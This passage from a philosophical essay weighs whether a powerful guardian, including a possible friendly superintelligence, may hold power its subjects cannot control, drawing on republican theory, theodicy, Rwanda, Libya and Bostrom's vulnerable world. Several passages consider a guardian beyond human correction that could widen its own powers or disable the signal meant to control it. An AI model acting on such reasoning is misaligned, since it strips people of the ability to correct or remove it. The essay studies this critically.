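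Luck also gives a terrorist group and a rogue nation as examples of people someone should dominate. But a police force that answers to the public can stop terrorists, so these examples do not show that anyone needs uncontrolled power. The aliens are a better example because all of humanity is in the wrong, and an AI that humanity controlled would have joined the attack. His argument therefore supports uncontrolled power mainly when the people who would control it are themselves the danger.

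Even then, the power is desirable only if the right kind of agent holds it, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind. If it weren't, nobody could remove humanity from its care the way a court can remove a child from a violent parent.

### Controls and the strength to enforce

Republicans object only to uncontrolled power, so an authority could try to satisfy them by accepting controls. But any effective control might also make the authority too weak to enforce its rules.

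One possibility is to let people contest the authority's decisions. Sparrow quotes Pettit's suggestion that interference is not arbitrary if people can more or less effectively contest it. This need not weaken the authority much. Officials could quarantine a traveller at once and let her appeal to a court the next day, and if she won, they would release her and pay her for the lost time. But if officials can ignore the court whenever they like, her release depends on their goodwill. The right to contest therefore works only if someone can make the authority obey the court, or remove the authority if it refuses.

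The power of removal affects how strong the authority can be. Let W be the greatest strength that a wrongdoer can muster, S the authority's strength, and R the strength with which its subjects could together override it. The authority can stop the wrongdoer only if S > W, and its subjects can override it only if R > S. It can meet both conditions if

W < S < R.

If the strongest gang can muster a strength of 20 and the people together can muster 100, an authority with a strength of 50 can defeat the gang and still answer to the people. A police force in a stable democracy is roughly in this position. But if a rogue army could muster 150, an authority of 50 would lose to it, and an authority of 200 would dominate the people because nobody could override it. This dilemma arises only when a wrongdoer is at least as strong as all the people acting together.

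The wrongdoers may also be a majority of the subjects. Suppose 80 people out of 100 want to drive out the other 20, and each person has a strength of one. An authority with a strength of 50 can't protect the minority. An authority with a strength of 90 can, but more than 90 people have to join forces to remove it. If it kept 10 subjects loyal, or frightened them into staying at home, it could do what it liked to the other 90.

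People can sometimes control an authority that is stronger than they are. They might pay its soldiers, or build a guardian that stops working unless they renew its permission every month. But a wrongdoer could switch the guardian off by jamming the renewal signal for a month, so the signal needs protection from the strongest wrongdoer the guardian might have to fight. If the guardian itself provides that protection, its subjects control it only for as long as it lets them.

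Dividing the power among several holders often has smaller drawbacks. Simpson describes a country that can launch nuclear weapons only if three officials turn their keys at once. Suppose that each official, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse the power and a 95% chance of acting when it is needed.

| Who has to agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of acting when needed |
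|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 95% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.01% | 86% |

Requiring two out of three officials to agree makes the authority safer and more reliable than a single official. This advantage would disappear if the officials all failed together, as three copies of the same machine might. Dividing power also does more to reduce misuse than to satisfy republicans. Officials with keys know one another and have a procedure for acting together, and Lovett and Pettit say that this kind of group can dominate people, so outsiders still need some control over them.

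The remaining option is an authority that is unable to do most things. Pettit describes a team of lifeguards with a plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a current carrying a swimmer out to sea. The lifeguards would dominate people on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, but if they can only rescue people, they can do their job without being a threat to anyone. Similarly, a guardian could be able to shoot down missiles but unable to arrest anybody.

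Limiting an authority's powers works when it knows in advance what kind of harm it has to stop. If it can shoot down missiles but cannot enter a building, an attacker can build a weapon indoors and smuggle it out by lorry. Each new method of attack gives people a reason to widen the authority's powers, and an authority that could cope with any method would have few limits left. If it could widen its own powers, those limits would last only as long as it chose to keep them.

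In ordinary conditions, therefore, republicans can accept the restraint argument if step 5 also requires that an authority with enforcement power be accountable. Its subjects must be able to demand reasons for what it does, contest its decisions and, ultimately, take the power away. Reluctance to use force does not make an authority accountable, and neither does a promise to step down if asked, unless its subjects could enforce that promise. Many existing governments also fail this requirement, but most of them could meet it and still be strong enough to catch thieves.

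The condition is harder to insist on when a wrongdoer could be stronger than everyone else together. Even then, Pettit's distinction between having power and possibly acquiring it seems to count against an unaccountable guardian, because the guardian would dominate people from the day they built it, while a wrongdoer who may never exist dominates nobody yet. If there is a 10% chance that such a wrongdoer will appear, accepting the guardian replaces a 10% risk of domination with certain domination. That is worse unless living under the wrongdoer would be more than ten times as bad as living under the guardian.

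Living under a guardian's power might well be better than living under a wrongdoer's, if the guardian would leave people alone and the wrongdoer would kill them. Republican theorists can take this difference into account, because Lovett and Pettit accept that someone with a kind master may be better off than someone with a cruel one, even though both are unfree. But people would have to judge the guardian's character before giving it power, because afterwards they would have no way to correct a mistake.

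## Responsibility for harms the guardian allows

One objection to restraint is that anyone who knows about a grave wrong, could stop it and declines to do so shares responsibility for it. If a guardian knows about a murder it could stop and chooses not to, the murderer is to blame, but the guardian may be as well.

Ordinary people often have a good reason for not stepping in, which is that it would have put them in danger. We don't expect a passer-by to wrestle with a man holding a knife. A guardian strong enough to control everybody can seldom give this reason, because it would risk very little by stepping in. The burdens described in step 3 of the restraint argument fall mainly on the people the guardian coerces, in this case the murderer.

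### Doing and allowing harm

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting him die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a challenge to this view by the philosopher James Rachels. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

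Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between harming and allowing harm affects how much justification an act needs, not how much blame someone deserves for an unjustified one. He thought your right not to be harmed must be harder to override than your right to be helped. Otherwise other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, and your body would in effect belong to everyone. He compared this with your right to keep people out of your home. A police officer needs less justification to enter than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by anyone else. Similarly, letting someone die for no good reason can be as bad as killing him.

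Quinn's view gives a guardian some reason to hold back, mainly when it might be using force on the wrong person. Suppose that force would do 10 units of harm, and that the guardian gives this harm five times the weight if it falls on someone innocent. If the guardian is 90% sure it has the right person, the extra weight raises the harm it must be preventing to justify force from about 11 units to about 16. If it is only 50% sure, the threshold rises from 20 units to 60.

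The distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't clear the guardian of responsibility. Jonathan Bennett, who thought the distinction had no moral importance of its own, said that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it".

A guardian may also have done more than stand by. Suppose a woman jumps from a burning building towards a net, and her enemy pulls the net away. It seems clear that he killed her, although he only removed something. Philosophers disagree more about someone who withdraws a net he provided himself. Jeff McMahan thinks such a person merely allows harm if the net was not yet in use, or if he would have had to go on supplying it. But a guardian that made people hand in their weapons and disband their patrols has taken away their own protection. If it then watches someone attack them, it is more like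 the enemy who pulled the net away than like a bystander.

### A lifeguard and a passer-by

Peter Singer argued that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter much less than a life. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, objects that this treats everyone at the pond alike. A lifeguard has a special duty to the swimmers because of her job, while a passer-by has to act only if his help is necessary, for example because the lifeguard refuses to act. She is then to blame both for failing the child and for leaving the rescue to him.

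A lifeguard may also have to risk more than an ordinary rescuer. Bauhn thinks that an ordinary rescuer must accept limited and temporary losses but not total and permanent ones. An opera singer should pull a man out of the water even if she catches a cold and cannot perform for a while, but she need not risk her life or her sight. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a rescue attempt in rough water with an 80% chance of killing the rescuer and a 10% chance of saving the child. It excuses a passer-by from trying but not a lifeguard. That seems too harsh, since eight lifeguards would die on average for every child saved, but a lifeguard should accept some danger that a passer-by could refuse.

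A guardian that has accepted its job has a duty to protect people, as a lifeguard does. It usually also has a passer-by's duty to help, because nobody else can. States, for example, forbid private armies, and people who trust the police don't hire bodyguards. A guardian that nobody invited takes on the lifeguard's duty if it prevents people from protecting one another, even if it never agreed to protect anyone.

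But a lifeguard doesn't have to prevent every mishap. She would be bad at her job if she hauled back every child who swallowed seawater and every strong swimmer who went out in the cold. She can be reluctant to interfere and still be a good lifeguard, as long as she goes in when someone is drowning. Step 5 sets a threshold below which the guardian should not use force, but it doesn't settle whether the guardian may refuse to use force above that threshold. The lifeguard comparison suggests that sometimes the guardian must use it.

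### A God who could intervene

The most developed debate about a good and powerful agent that holds back is over the problem of evil, the question of how a loving God could exist when there is so much suffering.

Process theologians, who follow Whitehead in rejecting a God modelled on Caesar, answer that God can only persuade. Griffin (2000), in *Traditional Free Will Theodicy and Process Theodicy*, denies that God made the world out of nothing. He thinks creatures have always had some power of their own, which God can influence but never wholly control. The Center for Open and Relational Theology's *Why Can’t God Do More?* quotes his further reason that God is not "one finite, localized agent among many others", and so has no hand to grab a murderer's arm. Griffin accepts that God encouraged the development of creatures who can do great evil, but thinks this risk was inseparable from the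 good they can do and enjoy. On his view God is not to blame, because God, like the unarmed bystander, can do no more.

Free-will theists such as David Basinger and William Hasker think that God can override people's choices but seldom does, which makes God reluctant in the sense used here. Griffin objects that a God with this power should at least have prevented the worst evils, such as the Holocaust and the massacres in Rwanda. *Human Coercion* (Basinger 1986) quotes him as saying that God could have briefly overridden human freedom to convert Hitler or give him a heart attack.

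Basinger replies that process theologians cannot both praise pure persuasion and blame a God who relies on it. Several of them approve of force between human beings. Charles Hartshorne thought conscientious people should keep the power of brute force "as a last resort against the unscrupulous". If that is right, God would presumably use force too if able, and being unable to is an unfortunate weakness. But if a perfect God would never use force, it is hard to see why people should, or why the free-will theists' God is wrong to hold back.

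Griffin could accept that God's inability to coerce is unfortunate and still maintain his charge. But Basinger's dilemma also applies to guardians. Anyone who wants a police force accepts that persuasion is not always best, so a guardian can't justify inaction by claiming that force is never better.

### Replies from freedom, order and growth

Hasker argues in *The Problem of Evil in Process Theism and Classical Free Will Theism* (2000) that if free moral choice is very valuable, God would destroy that value by interfering every time someone was about to do wrong. Griffin answers that most critics ask God to interfere only in some of the worst cases. He also suggests that God could have given people only the illusion of freedom, since they would have enjoyed their lives just as much. Hasker replies in *Bitten to Death by Ducks* (2000) that this suggestion implies that falsely believing you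 are loved is worth as much as being loved.

A guardian doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it can stop a murder without controlling anybody's mind. If the police grab a man's arm as he is about to stab his neighbour, he has still freely chosen to stab her and loses only the chance to succeed. If he had killed her, she would have lost all her future choices. The reply from freedom therefore puts his choice ahead of hers, and it needs a further premise to justify that.

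Theologians can defend God's permitting evil with some premises that don't apply to a guardian. Many believers think that God can make up for a victim's suffering after death, but a guardian can't promise that. Basinger (1991), in *Process Theism Versus Free-Will Theism*, says that most free-will theists value a world that contains freedom, and do not claim that God permits each particular evil for the sake of some good. The value of freedom may be a reason to create free people, but a guardian finds people already free, and they would remain free if it stopped a genocide.

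Another reply, from Hasker, is that a natural world in need of frequent correction would be a failure, and that some destructive things help to hold it together. Hurricanes and monsoons, for instance, bring rain to places that would otherwise have permanent drought. Griffin objects that an all-powerful God need not have made a world that depends on hurricanes. This objection doesn't apply to a limited authority, which has to deal with the world as it is. Destroying a dictator's army, for example, may remove the only thing that kept rival militias from fighting. So Hasker's reply suits a guardian better than God. But it supports caution about side effects rather than unpredictable intervention, because people can plan their lives more easily if the guardian stops every attempted murder it sees than if it lets some of them go ahead.

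Hasker also thinks that if God routinely prevented evil, people would have much less incentive to form communities that restrain it. This worry does apply to a guardian. Suppose neighbours stop half of all attacks on one another, and a new guardian could stop 40% by itself. If the neighbours remain watchful, and each side is as likely to stop an attack the other misses as any other attack, together they stop 70%. If the neighbours leave everything to the guardian, only 40% are stopped, which is fewer than before it came. A guardian should therefore leave people as much of their own protection as they can manage, but this doesn't justify standing by once their efforts have failed.

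The theologian John Hick had gone further and argued that hardship helps people develop moral character. He said that if God prevented the worst evils, the next worst would become the worst, and there would be "nowhere to stop" short of paradise. Griffin points out that parents manage to stop somewhere between overprotecting their children and leaving them in serious danger. He adds that suffering crushes many people instead of improving them. Hick's argument about stopping also works only if the guardian always prevents whichever evils are the worst that remain. A guardian could instead follow a fixed rule, such as one against killing, which wouldn't extend to insults if killings became rare. Even if a murder improves the survivors' character, it doesn't benefit the victim.

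Hasker asks critics for a well-supported criterion of when God must intervene. He rejects the obvious one, that God should prevent every evil that serves no greater good. If people knew God followed that rule, they would assume that any evil God allowed was for the best, and they would have little reason to fight it. People could likewise misread a guardian's inaction as a sign that nothing serious was happening. But a guardian, unlike a silent God, can tell people which harms it will leave them to deal with.

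Griffin offers a rough list of cases that call for intervention, including genocide and the sexual abuse of children. Hasker replies that a vague list is no criterion, and that people should defer to infinite wisdom about when to step in. A limited authority can't claim that deference. It makes mistakes, so people have good reason to demand an explanation when it does nothing. It can also promise to stop a genocide without having a complete theory of when to act.

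In *Problems with Sanders's View of Providence*, Oord asks how victims of the Boston Marathon bombing would respond to the idea that God could have prevented it and chose not to. The same question is a useful test of a guardian's reasons for not using force. A victim might accept the explanation that the guardian did not know about the attack, or that force would have killed more people, but she would have no reason to accept that it was respecting the bomber's freedom.

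### Rwanda in 1994

In October 1993 the United Nations Security Council authorised a peacekeeping force of 2,548 soldiers for Rwanda. The force was to support a peace agreement between the government and the rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, and to help keep the capital, Kigali, secure. It had no clear authority to fight except in self-defence. In January 1994 its commander, Roméo Dallaire, reported an informant's claim that militias were registering the city's Tutsi to kill them. Dallaire planned to seize the militias' weapons, but UN officials in New York forbade it because they thought it went beyond his mandate.

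The genocide began on 7 April. Soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers that day, and Belgium decided to withdraw its troops, who were the best equipped in the force. About 2,000 people had taken refuge at a school in Kigali because Belgian peacekeepers were there. When the peacekeepers left on 11 April, killers waiting nearby murdered most of the refugees. On 21 April the Security Council cut the force to 270. In May it authorised 5,500, but governments sent troops so slowly that few had arrived when the rebels won the war in July. By then the killers had murdered about 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi.

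In 1999, an independent UN inquiry into the Rwandan genocide, chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, blamed the UN system as a whole, and above all a lack of resources and political will. It concluded that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. The political scientist Alan Kuperman is less optimistic. He estimates that even a large American force, sent as soon as Washington could have known that this was a genocide, would have saved about 125,000 people and arrived too late for most of the victims.

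Even if Kuperman is right, failing to save 125,000 people is an enormous loss. But the blame does not fall equally on everyone. Dallaire wanted to act and his superiors refused permission, which put him in the position of the officer outside a locked door without a warrant. The reluctance came from the governments that could have reinforced him. On Bauhn's account, a state without a treaty or an alliance owes foreigners only the passer-by's duty, limited by what it owes its own citizens. But these governments owed more, because most had joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, which commits its members to prevent genocide, and the Security Council had sent the soldiers whom the people at the school relied on.

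For weeks, American officials avoided calling the killings in Rwanda a genocide. A Defense Department paper of May 1994 warned that using the word could commit the government to doing something. So a promise to act once a limit is passed can also give an authority a motive not to notice that it has been passed.

### The responsibility to protect, and Libya

The failure in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia a year later led governments to look for a clearer rule. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that states have a responsibility to protect their people. If a state failed to do so and many people were dying, others could use force as a last resort, provided that they had the right intention, used no more force than necessary and had a reasonable chance of success.

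The UN's members adopted a weaker version at a summit in 2005. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Each state must protect its own population from these, and if it is "manifestly failing" and peaceful means are inadequate, the others are prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case. The summit left out the commission's tests for using force, left each of the five permanent members free to veto any action, and did not say when the Council must act.

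In March 2011 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi's troops were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had threatened to show no mercy to those who resisted. The UN Security Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation. Air strikes began two days later and drove Gaddafi's troops back. NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels captured and killed him. Rival militias then refused to disarm, and by 2014 the country was in another civil war.

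The British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians in Libya was overstated, and that an intervention to protect them had drifted into a policy of regime change. Kuperman estimates that NATO's intervention made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. His figures depend on the guess that Gaddafi would have retaken Benghazi quickly without a massacre, which nobody can check. Defenders of the intervention point to Syria, where the West did not intervene against the government in 2011 and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

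Libya is a strong argument against intervening more readily if that means acting on poor evidence and then pursuing larger aims. It is a weaker argument against stopping the advance on Benghazi, which the committee thought had taken less than 24 hours. After that, the coalition went from acting as a guardian to deciding who should not rule Libya. But if it had stopped there, Gaddafi would still have been in power, and the coalition might have had to patrol the sky for years, as American and British aircraft did over northern Iraq from 1991 to 2003.

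Going further in Libya also made it harder to protect other people. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, Russia said it feared a repeat of what NATO had done in Libya.

### A limit to reluctance

Rwanda shows that a guardian needs a threshold beyond which refusing to act is wrong, and Libya shows that this threshold should not be low. Force is worth using if pH, the harm it can be expected to prevent, is greater than C, the harm it does. A guardian could consider itself permitted to act when pH exceeds C, but obliged to act only when pH is many times larger than C, say ten times. Between those two thresholds, it could use its judgement.

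Suppose that in April 1994 governments had seen only an even chance of saving Kuperman's 125,000 people, and had expected an intervention to kill 2,000. Then pH was 62,500, more than 30 times C, and they were obliged to act. Now suppose there was an even chance of a massacre of 10,000 people in Benghazi, and a war would also kill 2,000. In that case pH was 5,000, so governments were allowed to intervene but could decently have refused. If the chance of a massacre was one in ten, they should have stayed out. These numbers are invented, and real governments would argue about every one of them, but the two cases are far enough apart that moderate errors would not reverse them. (For harms that would end everything, even a tiny p would pass the limit, which creates problems of its own.)

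The guardian should state the limit in advance, so that its subjects know what they still have to protect themselves against and potential killers know when it must act. Some killers would then stay just below the limit, such as a dictator who stops at 900 deaths because he knows the guardian must act at 1,000. So the guardian should keep its permission to act earlier, and the limit should count the deaths it expects as well as past ones.

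The duty should also end when the danger does. Once the guardian has stopped a massacre, it may have to prevent another, but it has no duty to choose the country's next government.

Someone other than the guardian should decide whether a case has passed the limit, so that the guardian does not judge its own obligations, as the Americans who avoided the word "genocide" did. An independent court or panel could announce its finding within days. Governments can ignore such a finding, as could a guardian that nobody can overrule, but they would have to openly refuse to act and could no longer claim ignorance.

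## Rogue actors and the cost of waiting

A guardian that accepts a duty to stop massacres can still fail if it learns of one too late. Militias and armies take time to organise, and somebody usually notices. In Rwanda, Dallaire received a warning three months before the killing began. But one person with a destructive enough weapon might give no warning, and force would be useless after the attack.

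The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have worked it out sooner or later. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would still have been everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

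Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something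 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### One in a million

Suppose a million people could make such a weapon, and each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is

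1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

a year. If the threat of punishment deterred 99% of the people who would otherwise have tried, the chance would fall to about 1% a year. But over a century, a risk of 1% a year again adds up to about 63%.

The remaining 1% are also the people whom threats don't deter. A man who plans to die in the explosion has no reason to fear punishment. Bostrom points out that some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

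Persuading people not to want destruction would help less than it seems. Suppose the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 100,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then save civilisation only if the number needed fell between the new total and the old one, which has about a 6% chance. Bostrom, reasoning similarly, guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

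The post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is surely true, and it matters how few they are. If each person's yearly chance of trying is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the chance of an attempt falls to 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. But the number of people with access matters too. If only 1,000 people could make the weapon, and each still had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the risk would also be 0.1% a year.

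Bostrom suggests several ways to limit access. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. These measures involve some coercion, but they mostly affect a few specialists and don't require anyone to guess who is dangerous. They would not have prevented someone from making a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

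The danger may also end. If someone invents a good defence after ten years, a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10%, not 63%. An authority that can't remove a danger may still be able to keep it small until then.

### When to act before the evidence is in

Suppose an authority suspects a man of planning an attack. Let p be the chance that he is guilty, C the harm of using force on him, and L the loss if his attack succeeds. Let r be the chance, given that he is guilty, that waiting for better evidence makes it too late to stop him.

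If the authority acts now, it does harm C for certain. If it waits and he is innocent, it eventually clears him and does no harm. If it waits and he is guilty, there is a chance r that it loses L, and a chance 1 − r that it catches him later and has to use force on him anyway. So it should act now if

C < p[rL + (1 − r)C].

If there is no chance that waiting will be too late, r is zero and the right-hand side is pC, which is always less than C, so the authority should wait, however terrible the attack would be. If waiting is certain to be too late, r is one and the authority should act when pL > C, which is the rule from the start of the argument with L in place of H.

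Suppose C is 10, p is 5% and L is 1,000. The authority should act now if r is above 19%. If L is 1,000,000, it should act now if r is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

An official can reasonably guess whether a chance is above or below 19%, but nobody can tell whether it is one in 2,000 or one in 10,000, so for the gravest dangers an official who wants to use force can always claim that the condition is met. Very small chances of disaster also count against using force, and an authority that counts them only when they favour action will act far too often. If arresting the man had a one-in-100,000 chance of setting off a disaster just as bad, perhaps because he works for a foreign government, that would add another 10 to C and double the threshold for r.

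### Preventive policing

Bostrom concludes that a world where weapons of mass destruction were easy to make would need preventive policing that could intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. If people made one attempt a year, the police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to keep the chance of a successful attack over a century below 1%.

Bostrom describes what this might involve in a sketch called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or show more of the scene, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it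 could cover the whole world for less than 1% of the world's economic output. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

The officer's options form a small enforcement pyramid that he can climb in minutes. Close surveillance lets an authority use force more sparingly, because the authority can see whether a suspect is building a weapon and wait until the last moment to stop him. In the rule, surveillance lowers r. People in this world would always be watched, even though they might rarely meet a police officer.

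Mistakes are a bigger problem than the cost of the equipment. Suppose an authority screens a million people, one of whom will attack this year, and the screening wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. A flagged person would therefore have only about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people. Across eight billion people, it would flag about eight million innocent people a year.

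Whether the authority should act on such a weak suspicion depends on what it does to the people it flags. The last two columns of the table show how high r must be before the authority should act now.

| What happens to a suspect | C | If the loss is 1,000 | If the loss is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police detain him | 10 | Never act now | 1% |
| The police search his home | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |

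A search can also serve as a second test. If searches wrongly incriminate one innocent suspect in 100, only about ten innocent people remain for each attacker, and the chance that a remaining suspect is guilty rises to about 9%. Detaining him to prevent a loss of 1,000 then makes sense if r is above about 10%. The advice to try milder means first therefore still applies to rogue actors, as long as the authority can try those means quickly.

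Governments might not be this patient. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That support might be justified if no gentler policy would work, but a frightened public is unlikely to check whether one would.

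### Power on standby

Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining the following week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have to impose intense controls within days or hours, but a surveillance system takes years to build. He suggests they could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

This is the restraint argument applied to surveillance, and it has the drawback that worries republicans. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Sanchez's warning that cameras installed in every home, to be used only with a warrant, might be operated scrupulously for many years and then fall into the hands of people who panicked or meant harm. If the chance of someone taking over the system and abusing it were 0.1% each year, it would be about 10% over a century.

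Bostrom thinks good design could reduce this danger. The system might run only with permission from several independent parties, and show each official only the information she needed. But like the requirement that officials turn their keys together, extra permissions could stop the system from working when somebody needs it within the hour.

National systems may not be enough either. If one person anywhere can start a pandemic that kills billions, one country that refuses to watch its citizens puts everybody at risk. Even if each of 200 states had a 99% chance of running its system properly, the chance that all of them did would be only 13%. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore thinks stabilising the world against this kind of weapon might also take global governance, by which he means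 some institution or power that can make states cooperate. For the purposes of his hypothesis, either a world government or a single dominant superpower could provide this.

Global governance would also help where the danger comes from governments themselves. Suppose a new weapon let whichever country struck first destroy its rival and escape retaliation. Two peaceful governments might each attack for fear that the other would do so first, a motive Hobbes called diffidence. Better policing within each country would not stop them, so someone would have to take the weapon away from both.

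Bostrom's argument supports only a power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the most serious disputes between states. But surveillance that can detect someone building a bomb could also be used to monitor political dissent, such as printing leaflets.

### Which tyranny to risk

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people may have more to fear from a world government than from the dangers it is supposed to prevent. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. On the blog Econlib (2008), he quotes his own warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government. He thinks one of the main lessons of totalitarian history is that people underrate moderation and inaction, because few problems turned out to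 be as intolerable as they seemed. He also admits that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of world tyranny.

Caplan makes clear that the 5% is a guess. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. But both countries had freer and richer neighbours that their people and some of their leaders could envy, and a world government would have no neighbours.

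Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of a devastating attack this century from 20% to 5%, but raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 1% to 10%. The surveillance would be worth having only if the tyranny would be less than about 1.7 times as bad as the attack. The tyranny could easily be worse than that, because devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave 85% of people alive and able to rebuild, while a government that could see everything might prevent anyone from ever replacing it. If the attack would kill everyone, the surveillance looks much better.

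Bostrom reasonably replies that refusing to build such a system might not prevent tyranny. Governments that had just lost several cities would probably build one in a panic, with fewer safeguards than if they had started in calmer times. But if no such attack ever came, a system built carefully in advance would have created an unnecessary danger.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same trade-off in an essay on the wish to control everything. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that perfect central coordination means "you risk Stalin", while having no central authority leaves everyone trapped in destructive competition. Carlsmith does not try to settle which risks of tyranny to accept in order to avoid which threats, though he calls it a question "to really not get wrong". He thinks people often answer it by temperament when they ought to look at the details. He would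 make it illegal to build biological weapons in a basement and thinks it fine to regulate nuclear weapons, and he would accept similar rules for AI if the same reasons apply.

His examples suggest that how people make a weapon matters as much as how many it could kill. States can control nuclear weapons by guarding uranium and plutonium, which hardly affects most people's lives. Controlling home-made biological weapons might mean licensing laboratories and monitoring the companies that sell DNA. Only a weapon made from things everyone owns would require the authority to watch everyone. It would be a mistake to accept surveillance on that scale for a danger that officials could control by watching a few hundred suppliers.

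Carlsmith also notes that a vulnerable world is, by definition, one where catastrophe follows unless people leave the default condition. Once somebody assumes this, almost any control seems justified. It is difficult to find out whether the assumption is true, and people should want more evidence before accepting it than before adopting a rule about laboratory licences.

### The American atomic monopoly

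Between the summer of 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, inspect every country and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. As in Hobbes's problem, neither side would do its part first without some assurance that the other would do the same.

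The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought this chance would not last. Several times between 1945 and 1948, he argued that the West should use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, and should threaten war if it refused. Scholars still disagree about how far he was prepared to go. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he did not repent of this view. He had thought the Russians would probably give way, but accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called.

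Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people and kept the Soviet Union from ever getting the bomb, and that a later nuclear war between two armed superpowers would have killed 500 million. The early war would have saved lives on average if the chance of the later one was above 2%. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. Russell's preferred policy looks even better by this arithmetic. If the threat had a 90% chance of succeeding without a war, the expected death toll would have been one million, and the threshold would be only 0.2%.

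But it is doubtful that a war would have worked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. And defeating the Soviet Union once would not have been enough. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the Americans would have had to keep threatening other countries, some of them allies, or govern the world themselves.

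If the war had only a one-in-four chance of preventing nuclear war for good, the threshold would rise from 2% to 8%. If one also follows Quinn and gives deaths one causes more weight than deaths one allows, say five times as much, the threshold would rise to 40%. Most of the dead would have been civilians who had no say in whether their government built a bomb, so it seems right to give their deaths extra weight.

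The threat might also have failed. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal rather than using the bomb. After that, Stalin had some reason to doubt that they would destroy Moscow over his refusal to admit inspectors.

The Americans were also wrong about how long they could wait. In the summer of 1949, their intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but it tested one that August. Bostrom writes that even without spies the Soviet programme would have taken only a year or two longer.

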